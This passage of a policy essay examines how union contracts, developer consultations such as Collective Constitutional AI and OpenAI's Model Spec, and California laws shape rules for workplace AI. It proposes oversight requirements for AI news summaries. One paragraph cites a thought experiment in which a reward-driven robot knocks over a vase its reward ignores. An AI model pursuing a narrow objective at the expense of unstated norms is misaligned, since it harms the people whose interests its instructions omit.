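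Union leaders and staff also affect which clauses exist. At Solid State Books, the AI wording came from the national bargaining department of the booksellers' union, UFCW. The store's first contract followed the one at another Washington bookseller, Politics and Prose, which helped the two sides finish in 17 days, according to UFCW's *Solid State Books Workers in D.C. Ratify a First Union Contract* (2023). About 70 Politics and Prose employees, in the same union local, ratified a new contract in February 2026. The highlights in UFCW's *Bookstore Workers in Washington, D.C. Ratify a New Contract* (2026) include an extra holiday and protection against having to close the store one night and open it the next morning, but nothing on AI. Booksellers at the two companies probably feel similarly about AI, so the difference more likely arose because Solid State's negotiators had suitable wording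 available or because Politics and Prose objected.

Unions often borrow wording for their contracts. Kresge's inventory is meant to inform people rather than supply model language, yet AFT recommends it to its affiliates as an excellent source of "contract language to emulate". Borrowing is sensible, because a small local can't afford to draft everything from scratch. But it means that similar clauses in twenty contracts may reflect one lawyer's judgment rather than what each group of workers wanted.

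The survey of union members suggests the same. About 54 percent of members of the Service Employees International Union reported a provision on monitoring, compared with 17 percent in the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees. Both unions represent many public employees, so dislike of automated monitoring is unlikely to be three times as common in one as in the other. Differences in leaders' priorities, employers and what the unions tell members about the contract could all contribute to the gap.

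Members have some influence on what their union asks for. In the survey, 70 percent said their union had asked members for their views before the last contract, and 41 percent said it had invited them to bargaining sessions. But a ratification vote covers the whole package, so even the majorities above 90 percent for the writers' and screen performers' 2026 contracts are weak evidence of what members think of the AI terms. When UFCW asked Solid State's shop steward, Ben Lieberman, about the new contract, he mentioned the clearer wage structure and breaks of fifteen minutes instead of ten, but not AI, at least in his quoted remarks.

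### Demands, terms and polls together

Opening demands are less affected by the employer's resistance than final terms are, but unions inflate them to leave room for concessions. Poll respondents can favor every protection without giving up anything to get it. These weaknesses are different enough that a conclusion is fairly safe when demands, final terms and polls all support it.

The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, released the most extensive recent polling on May 12, 2026. In AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, 94 percent agree that workers should know if AI is monitoring them. Only 7 percent of those currently working say their employer has disclosed how or when AI monitors them, and 70 percent say it hasn't. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample as 1,588 people and reports more than 90 percent support for human oversight of employment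 decisions.

The AFL-CIO was testing its own platform, and hardly anyone would say that employers should monitor people secretly, so these numbers should be discounted somewhat. Some of the 70 percent may work for employers that don't monitor anyone with AI and so have nothing to disclose. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports slightly lower support for the platform among voters: 85 percent for telling workers about AI monitoring, 79 percent for meaningful human oversight, 78 percent for sharing AI's profits with workers and 72 percent for giving workers a voice in how employers introduce AI.

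| Wish | What unions have demanded | What contracts provide | What surveys add |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know about AI tools | Advance notice; a full inventory at Kaiser | Notice in many contracts, often only for major changes | 94% want to know about AI monitoring |
| To have a person answer for decisions | Human review of published work and of personnel decisions | Review rules, few of which define enough review | More than 90% favor human oversight of employment decisions |
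| To keep jobs and pay | Bans on replacing people | Layoff bans with narrow wording; prices in entertainment | More than 90% favor job and privacy protections |
| To help choose and design tools | Early involvement; seats on decision-making committees | Mostly advisory committees | 72% of voters favor a voice; 38% of union members feel they have input |
| To limit how models behave | Very little | Very little | The published results don't cover it |

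The evidence is strongest that workers want to know about AI tools and want a person to answer for decisions. Both wishes appear in all three kinds of evidence, in very different jobs and in several countries. Some employers also accept them in principle, as *The New York Times* does with human review, and object mainly to putting them in a contract.

The evidence that workers want to keep their jobs and pay is just as strong, but the form of the protection is weak evidence of what they prefer. Screenwriters asked for a ban on AI writing and got a pay rule, and actors got a value test instead of the expected Tilly Tax. Both results reflect what the studios would accept, so the pay rule doesn't show that writers are happy to be replaced for enough money.

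It is less clear how much workers want to help choose and design tools. Some unions strongly want this. The hotel workers' union UNITE HERE argues that workers must take part in developing technology as well as introducing it, according to AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*. But a voice in how employers introduce AI had the least support among voters of the four items, and committees take up members' time. Weak committees might therefore reflect employers' resistance or members' preference for firm rules over committee work.

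The inference fails most clearly for monitoring. The polls strongly suggest that workers do not accept it, yet few of the contracts in the table restrict it, and one expressly allows it. Hertel-Fernandez also found that the industries where workers report the most monitoring are not the ones where union members report the most provisions on it. Among the nine industries he could compare, the relationship was, if anything, negative. A missing clause may therefore mean that the employer depends on the tool, or that the union asked for a clause and lost, as happened to Ontario hospital workers in a case Canadian HR Reporter described.

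All the contract evidence comes from a small part of the workforce. Axios reports that unions represented 11.2 percent of US workers in 2025. The share was about 36 percent in education, training and library jobs, but only 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. An actor's demand for consent before a studio copies her voice is weak evidence of what a bank clerk would ask for.

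A union could learn more about what its members want by asking them to choose between possible contracts. Before its next negotiation, the claims handlers' union could show each member several pairs of contracts, such as one with a 4 percent raise and another with a 3 percent raise and a ban on software that times their work. Their choices would show roughly how much pay they would give up for the ban. A poll about principles or a vote on a finished contract can't measure that.

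## Can bargaining serve as a way to specify AI conduct?

AI developers have already asked people to make similar choices, but between a model's possible answers rather than between contracts. The developers use the results in their own specifications, which cover much of what union contracts leave out, such as honesty and refusals. These exercises and bargaining differ most in who has the final say, but both are forms of participatory specification, in which the people an AI system affects help write its rules.

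### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model applies when it compares possible answers. Participants voted on short statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept the statements with broad support and reworded them as principles. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

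The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic did not release that model as a product, but it later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, which came out in March 2024.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise about the Model Spec, OpenAI's specification for its own models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. That figure may be too high, because OpenAI had earlier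 trained the reasoning model on human preference data, so it might have agreed with people even where the Spec was vague.

Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model used them to propose changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It rejected participants' wish for more individually tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

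OpenAI had a good reason for the rejection, since someone who judges a single persuasive message can't see what would happen if a system sent a million, each written for its reader. But participants had no way to contest the decision, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them. Participants also judged each behavior separately, without having to give up one thing to get another. Union negotiators have to make such trades, and members vote on the result.

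In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for good answers that participants had rated or written. When they tested the criteria on new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A crowd's criteria are therefore a rough guide to what any one member wants. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views. A union faces the same problem when it turns 300 members' wishes into one demand.

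The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes it around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Businesses that build on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the business.

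This chain of command includes employers but not unions. If the insurance company built its claims software on an OpenAI model, it could carry out the handlers' clause by instructing the model never to reject a claim on its own. But the company could withdraw that instruction the next day, and the model would have no basis for refusing the change. The union could get the instruction restored only through the contract.

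| Process | Who took part | What they decided | What changed in the AI | Who outside the company could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 experiment | About 1,000 US adults | Which principles to include in a public constitution | A research model; later, one principle for Claude 3 | Nobody |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Nothing directly; their rankings led to proposals | Some wording in the Spec | Nobody |
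| OpenAI's October 2026 Spec | OpenAI, which also collects public feedback | Values, boundaries and default behavior | The rules that OpenAI trains its models to follow | Nobody directly |
| Politico's 2024 contract | Politico and its journalists' union | Notice, ethical standards and human oversight | No model; Politico withdrew two products | The union, through an arbitrator |

A state can sue a company whose public statements mislead people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, partly over its public statements about safety. But the state chooses whether to bring such a case. A user who thinks a model has departed from the Spec can complain, and OpenAI decides what to do about it.

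### Why every list of rules has gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares setting an AI system's goals to writing a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation. In practice, all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, describing every case would cost too much, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. A designer specifying an AI system's objective has much the same difficulties.

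Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if the employment contract didn't mention vases. The worker knows that the employer would object, that a court would probably agree with the employer, and that colleagues would think badly of anyone who broke things to save time. Norms and institutions outside the contract supply what it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a longer list of rules can't solve the problem, and that AI systems will need some way to recognize and respond to such norms.

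OpenAI's latest Spec drops much of the detailed style guidance and, according to Newsroom America, asks models to consider context carefully and follow relevant social and professional norms. Politico's contract also relied on outside norms by requiring AI to comply with the outlet's standards of journalistic ethics. In both documents, the drafters deliberately left gaps, so it matters a great deal who fills them.

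Economists use the term "residual right of control" for the power to decide what a contract leaves open. In a union contract, a management-rights article gives this power to the employer, and clauses on notice, reopening and arbitration transfer part of it to workers or a neutral outsider. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model exercises judgment in each conversation, and OpenAI decides afterwards whether that judgment was good.

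Suppose the handlers' clause has been in force for eight months when the insurer buys a voice agent that phones customers and talks them into withdrawing weak claims. The clause forbids software from rejecting a claim before a handler reviews the file, but the voice agent does not reject claims. If the clause contained only that rule, the insurer could start using the agent immediately.

The notice requirement still applies, because the handlers' work includes discussing claims with customers. The insurer has to tell the union 45 days in advance and bargain if the union asks, even though nobody had voice agents in mind when they wrote the clause. The contract might also contain a reopener, a promise to renegotiate one article before the contract expires. A reopener could take effect every year, or when the insurer first buys a tool that talks to customers unsupervised. It wouldn't guarantee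 better terms, especially if the union had given up the right to strike over them.

If bargaining failed, the union could argue in arbitration that pressuring people to withdraw claims amounts to rejecting them. The arbitrator would consider the purpose of the review rule. The insurer could reasonably answer that the customers agreed to withdraw, and it might win. But the decision about whether the rule covered the new case would be made by someone neutral, after hearing both sides.

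Labor arbitrators have long filled gaps in contracts with norms from outside the text. In *Steelworkers v. Warrior & Gulf* (1960), the Supreme Court treated the established practices of an industry and a workplace as part of a union contract, even if the contract doesn't mention them. Such practices help less with AI because a workplace that bought a voice agent last month has no established practice for it. The first few arbitrators to hear AI disputes will have to rely more on the contract's purpose, and their awards will help create the practice that later arbitrators apply.

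### Turning an oversight duty into system requirements

Politico's contract requires AI used in newsgathering to "involve human oversight", but an engineer can't build a system from those words alone. Blycha and colleagues propose software that would check an AI agent's actions against legal clauses while the agent runs. They distinguish deterministic clauses, which a program can check exactly, from clauses that require evaluating meaning. They list empirical validation among the open questions, but the distinction still helps with Politico's clause.

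Suppose that another news site has signed the same clause and wants to publish AI summaries during a televised debate. Its requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | What the system does | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Holds every summary until an authorized editor approves it | Whether the summary is accurate and fair |
| Standards | Flags phrases that the stylebook bars | Whether a phrase is acceptable in a quotation |
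| Logs | Saves the transcript, model version, draft, edits, editor's name and times | Whether the records show real oversight |
| Corrections | Attaches a correction to the summary and sends it to everyone who received the original | Whether something is an error, and how prominently to correct it |
| Shutdown | Stops publishing when an authorized person orders it, or when no editor is on duty | Whether the errors are serious enough to stop |

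During the debate, one candidate promises to cut a tax, and the model attributes the promise to the other. The system holds the draft until an editor compares it with the transcript, corrects the name and approves it, and the log records each step. If the editor misses the mistake and a reader reports it, the site can use the log to find everyone who received the summary. Politico's union alleged that errors in Live Summaries disappeared, and a permanent record would make that much harder.

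The stylebook check is the easiest to automate, though it still needs judgment. A program can easily find "criminal migrants", the barred phrase that appeared in a Politico summary. But if a candidate used those words on stage, an editor might reasonably quote them, so the program should flag the phrase rather than delete it.

Review is harder to verify. The log might show that an editor approved 18 summaries in 40 seconds, which is too little time to read them. Requiring each draft to stay open for at least a minute wouldn't ensure review, because a busy editor could leave it open and answer email. A better test would be to put known errors into a few drafts, block those drafts from publication, and count how many errors the editors catch. People would still have to decide what catch rate is good enough, and the union and the publisher might well disagree.

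The time the same duty takes also varies widely. If a 90-minute debate produces a summary every five minutes, and each takes four minutes to check, the 18 summaries require 72 minutes of one editor's time. If the site also offers a product like Politico's Report-Builder and subscribers request 400 reports a day, checking them at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, or more than eight editors working full shifts. The site could check one report in twenty, but subscribers would then get 380 reports a day that nobody had read. It might do better to return only passages from articles that editors had already approved.

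If an outside company runs the software, the site has to obtain these functions through its purchase contract, because the clause doesn't bind the vendor.

Negotiators should also treat the table's five requirements as a minimum and keep the clause's general duty of oversight, so that an arbitrator can still deal with failures the list omits. A publisher could meet all five requirements and still mislead its readers, for instance by summarizing only one candidate's good moments. If the contract had defined oversight as those five requirements, the publisher would have complied with it.

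### Whom the contract doesn't represent

Unions represent only about one in nine US workers, and far fewer in finance, so the hypothetical claims handlers are unusual in having a union contract. Because bargaining leaves out most of the workforce, it seems a poor way to decide how AI should behave.

Low coverage matters less if good clauses spread. Non-union employers and legislators can copy them. Terms from a tiny Danish cleaning platform influenced an EU directive, and a California labor federation sponsored two bills that protect both union members and other workers. Unions also consult many more people than developers have, but OpenAI deliberately sought a varied group across 19 countries, while union members are concentrated in certain industries. Other workplaces can use a union contract as a tested draft, but it doesn't show that the people there agree to it.

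The handlers' negotiations also leave out the insurer's customers. Sometimes this does little harm because customers and handlers want the same thing. Communications Workers of America's *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California* describes a new state law that requires large businesses to provide timely access to human customer service agents during business hours. The union supported the law to protect its members' jobs, but it also benefits customers who are frustrated with chatbots.

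At other times, the groups' interests conflict. A patient might prefer an AI triage system that answers in ten seconds to a nurse who calls back in an hour. Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that people subject to an algorithmic system need their own representative bodies, such as tribal governments and tenant councils, that can consent to it, contest it or refuse it. Their argument concerns systems that perform public functions and rests partly on early modern Protestant political thought, so it doesn't transfer easily to a private insurer. It fits a government benefits office much better, because applicants there have interests that the clerks' union can't be expected to represent, even if the clerks know the software's mistakes well.

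Employers and unions can give outsiders a limited role. A hospital's AI committee could have a seat for patients, or a newspaper could publish its AI clause so that readers know what to complain about. Neither would give outsiders as much power as the union has.

Job seekers are worse off than customers because a clause can protect current employees at job seekers' expense. Suppose software reduces the number of handlers the insurer needs from 300 to 240, and the contract bans layoffs caused by AI. If about 30 handlers leave each year, the insurer can reach 240 by not hiring for two years. The ban then saves the jobs of 60 current handlers by eliminating 60 openings for new ones. This may still be the fairer result, since losing a job usually hurts more than not being offered a particular one. But the people who would have applied don't vote on the contract, and most will never know it affected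 them.

Critics can extend this into a broader charge that unions protect incumbents and impose higher prices or worse service on everyone else. Some clauses deserve that criticism. A simple test is whether a clause would still be worth having if every employee had a guaranteed job.

The insurer's review rule could pass the test. Suppose the software rejects 20,000 claims a year and a handler spends ten minutes reviewing each one, at a cost of $7. The rule then costs $140,000 a year. If 4 percent of the rejections are wrong, handlers catch three-quarters of the mistakes, and the average claim is worth $900, customers receive $540,000 a year that the insurer owed them. A rule requiring handlers to retype every approved claim would fail, because it would only create work and delay payments. If the software's error rate fell to 0.5 percent, the review rule would recover only $67,500 a year and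 might also fail, which is a good argument for a reopener.

### Slow rulings and absent developers

Politico's tools were withdrawn 21 months after the first grievance. In that time, a developer may release several new models, so the arbitrator may be judging a system that nobody uses anymore. A ruling that requires human review would still matter, though, because it applies to any model.

Negotiators can also set short deadlines or require the employer to suspend a disputed tool while the case is pending. Employers will resist a suspension, since a union could use a weak grievance to block a useful product for months. A two-week limit that only the arbitrator could extend would reduce this risk.

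OpenAI can change its Model Spec much faster than a union can change a contract. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that has changed substantially since 2024. The developer's process is clearly better for fixing a newly discovered safety flaw, but it is worse for promises that workers rely on when they plan their careers, because the developer can drop them just as quickly.

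The absence of developers from bargaining is harder to fix. An employer can refuse to buy a product that lacks logs or a review step, but an insurer with 300 claims handlers is a minor customer for a large AI company. Unions would have more influence if many employers made the same demand, for example under an agreement covering the whole insurance industry. Even then, buyers could get a new control panel more easily than a model with different values. Bargaining therefore seems a realistic way to specify when a person must approve an AI system's work, what records the system must keep and which tasks it may do at a particular workplace. It is a poor way to specify how a general-purpose model should answer political questions from the public.

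### Reforming bargaining law

The Economic Policy Institute wants policymakers to strengthen collective bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. According to the Center for American Progress, this bill would increase the penalties for union busting and protect workers who try to organize their colleagues. Under recent versions, if a new union and its employer can't agree on a first contract, they would go to mediation and, if necessary, binding arbitration. A separate bill, the Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act, would strengthen organizing rights for public employees, who in some states can't have a union contract.

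These bills address low coverage directly, but they are unlikely to become law soon. Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, writes in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (2026) that Republicans have repeatedly blocked federal legislation to strengthen labor law. Even if the PRO Act passed, workers would still have to organize and negotiate to get an AI clause. More unions also wouldn't lead to more rules on how models behave if employers could still refuse to discuss much of that subject.

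Two other think tanks want bargaining to cover whole industries. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that a high rate of union membership isn't always enough. If one insurer agrees to have claims handlers review every rejection and its competitors don't, it has higher costs and may lose customers. An industry-wide agreement removes that disadvantage and, as in Europe, can cover companies with few union members.

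The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also proposes industry standard boards. Such boards set or recommend minimum standards for an industry, and usually include representatives of workers and employers, often with public officials or members of the public. This is the most promising of the proposals for including outsiders, because a board for insurance could have a member who represents policyholders. It could also give vendors a single list of what every insurer in the state needs. But a board might be slow, and its members would need expert advice to avoid relying on vendors' descriptions of their own products.

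### California's 2026 worker laws

Supporters of workplace AI rules have been more successful in California. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026):

- **SB 947** bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information.
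- **SB 951** requires employers to include information about AI in the advance notices that California already requires before mass layoffs, relocations and closures. It applies when the technology "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses.
- **AB 1883** restricts surveillance that uses AI to infer emotions or collects data from the nervous system.
- **AB 1331** generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

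The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the two Senate bills because of compliance costs and potential penalties. In the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the sponsor called SB 947 the first law of its kind in the country.

SB 947 improves on some union clauses. Suppose a non-union insurer in California uses software to score its claims handlers and wants to dismiss the one with the lowest score. Under a clause like the one in St. Paul's schools, a manager could dismiss her simply by agreeing with the score. Under SB 947, if the score is the main reason, the manager has to find other relevant evidence to support it. Her files might show that she was slow because she handled the most complicated claims. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that in such cases the law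 requires notice to the worker and access to data. She would have these rights without belonging to a union, but not until July 1, 2027.

An insurer could try to avoid SB 947's duty to corroborate by describing the software's score as one factor among many, and a claims handler might find it hard to prove otherwise. The law gives handlers no right to negotiate over what the software measures. A union could treat the law as a minimum and bargain for a score that accounts for the difficulty of claims. SB 947's rules cover discipline and dismissal, so they don't help someone whose job application the software rejected.

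SB 951 could give unions an employer's own statement about AI's role in layoffs, which is the kind of evidence McClatchy's journalists needed after their layoffs. But an employer that wants to avoid blame has a reason to attribute job cuts to weak sales. The state's existing notice law also generally covers layoffs only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs within 30 days, so an employer that replaces four people a month may never have to send a notice. Even when the law requires disclosure, it doesn't stop the layoffs.

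Other laws in the package cover people whom a union contract can't. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a requirement that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias, which could benefit patients as well as staff. Another law protects the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgment when they work with AI.

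Statutes solve much of the coverage problem, but they are closer to a fixed list. If an employer finds a use of AI that SB 947 doesn't mention, workers have to wait for the legislature to act or hope that a court reads the law broadly. A notice-and-bargain clause could apply to the same use within weeks.

### Bargaining by people who supply data

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others whose work goes into AI systems bargain directly with AI companies, which would then be parties to the agreements. Trusted organizations would represent large groups of contributors and negotiate over pay, reporting and limits on what the companies may do with the resulting systems.

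The argument starts from the economics of information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero even when producing it was expensive. Most of the profit then goes to whoever can collect and process information on a large scale. AI makes this worse because it extracts value from public material much more efficiently. If producers can't earn a living, they will eventually produce less, and the AI systems that depend on their work will get worse too.

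A simplified example shows why journalists would have to bargain as a group. Suppose that 10,000 journalists have written a collection of local news worth $20 million to an AI developer. If one of them withdraws, the developer can find similar facts in the others' articles and loses perhaps $50. It would therefore pay no more than $50 to keep any one journalist's articles, or $500,000 in total if it dealt with each journalist separately. If they all threaten to withdraw together, it could lose the whole $20 million.

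Antitrust law may forbid independent sellers from agreeing on a price, an obstacle that Hilfr's freelance cleaners also faced. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create safe harbors, rules that clearly exempt groups of such sellers. They also doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough on its own, given AI companies' political influence and the difficulty of coordinating between countries. But safe harbors would also be regulation, so AI companies could lobby against them too.

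Ownership is a bigger problem for many creative workers. Hollywood's screenwriters can't withhold scripts that belong to the studios, and a newspaper usually owns what its staff write. Contributors also lose leverage if a developer can scrape the same material from websites or has already trained on it, so Vincent and colleagues advise producers to publish and license their work in ways that block such access as far as possible. They also ask researchers for better ways to measure how much particular data contributes to a model, since neither side can easily price that contribution now.

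A group that overcame these obstacles could ask for rules on AI conduct as well as money. For example, journalists who owned their work could require a chatbot to link to their articles and to stop repeating a claim once they had published a correction. They would have a reason to check compliance, and they could stop supplying new articles if the developer broke the agreement. This threat would work much better for news than for old novels, because a developer that has already trained a model on a novel doesn't need another copy, but it does need new articles to cover recent events.
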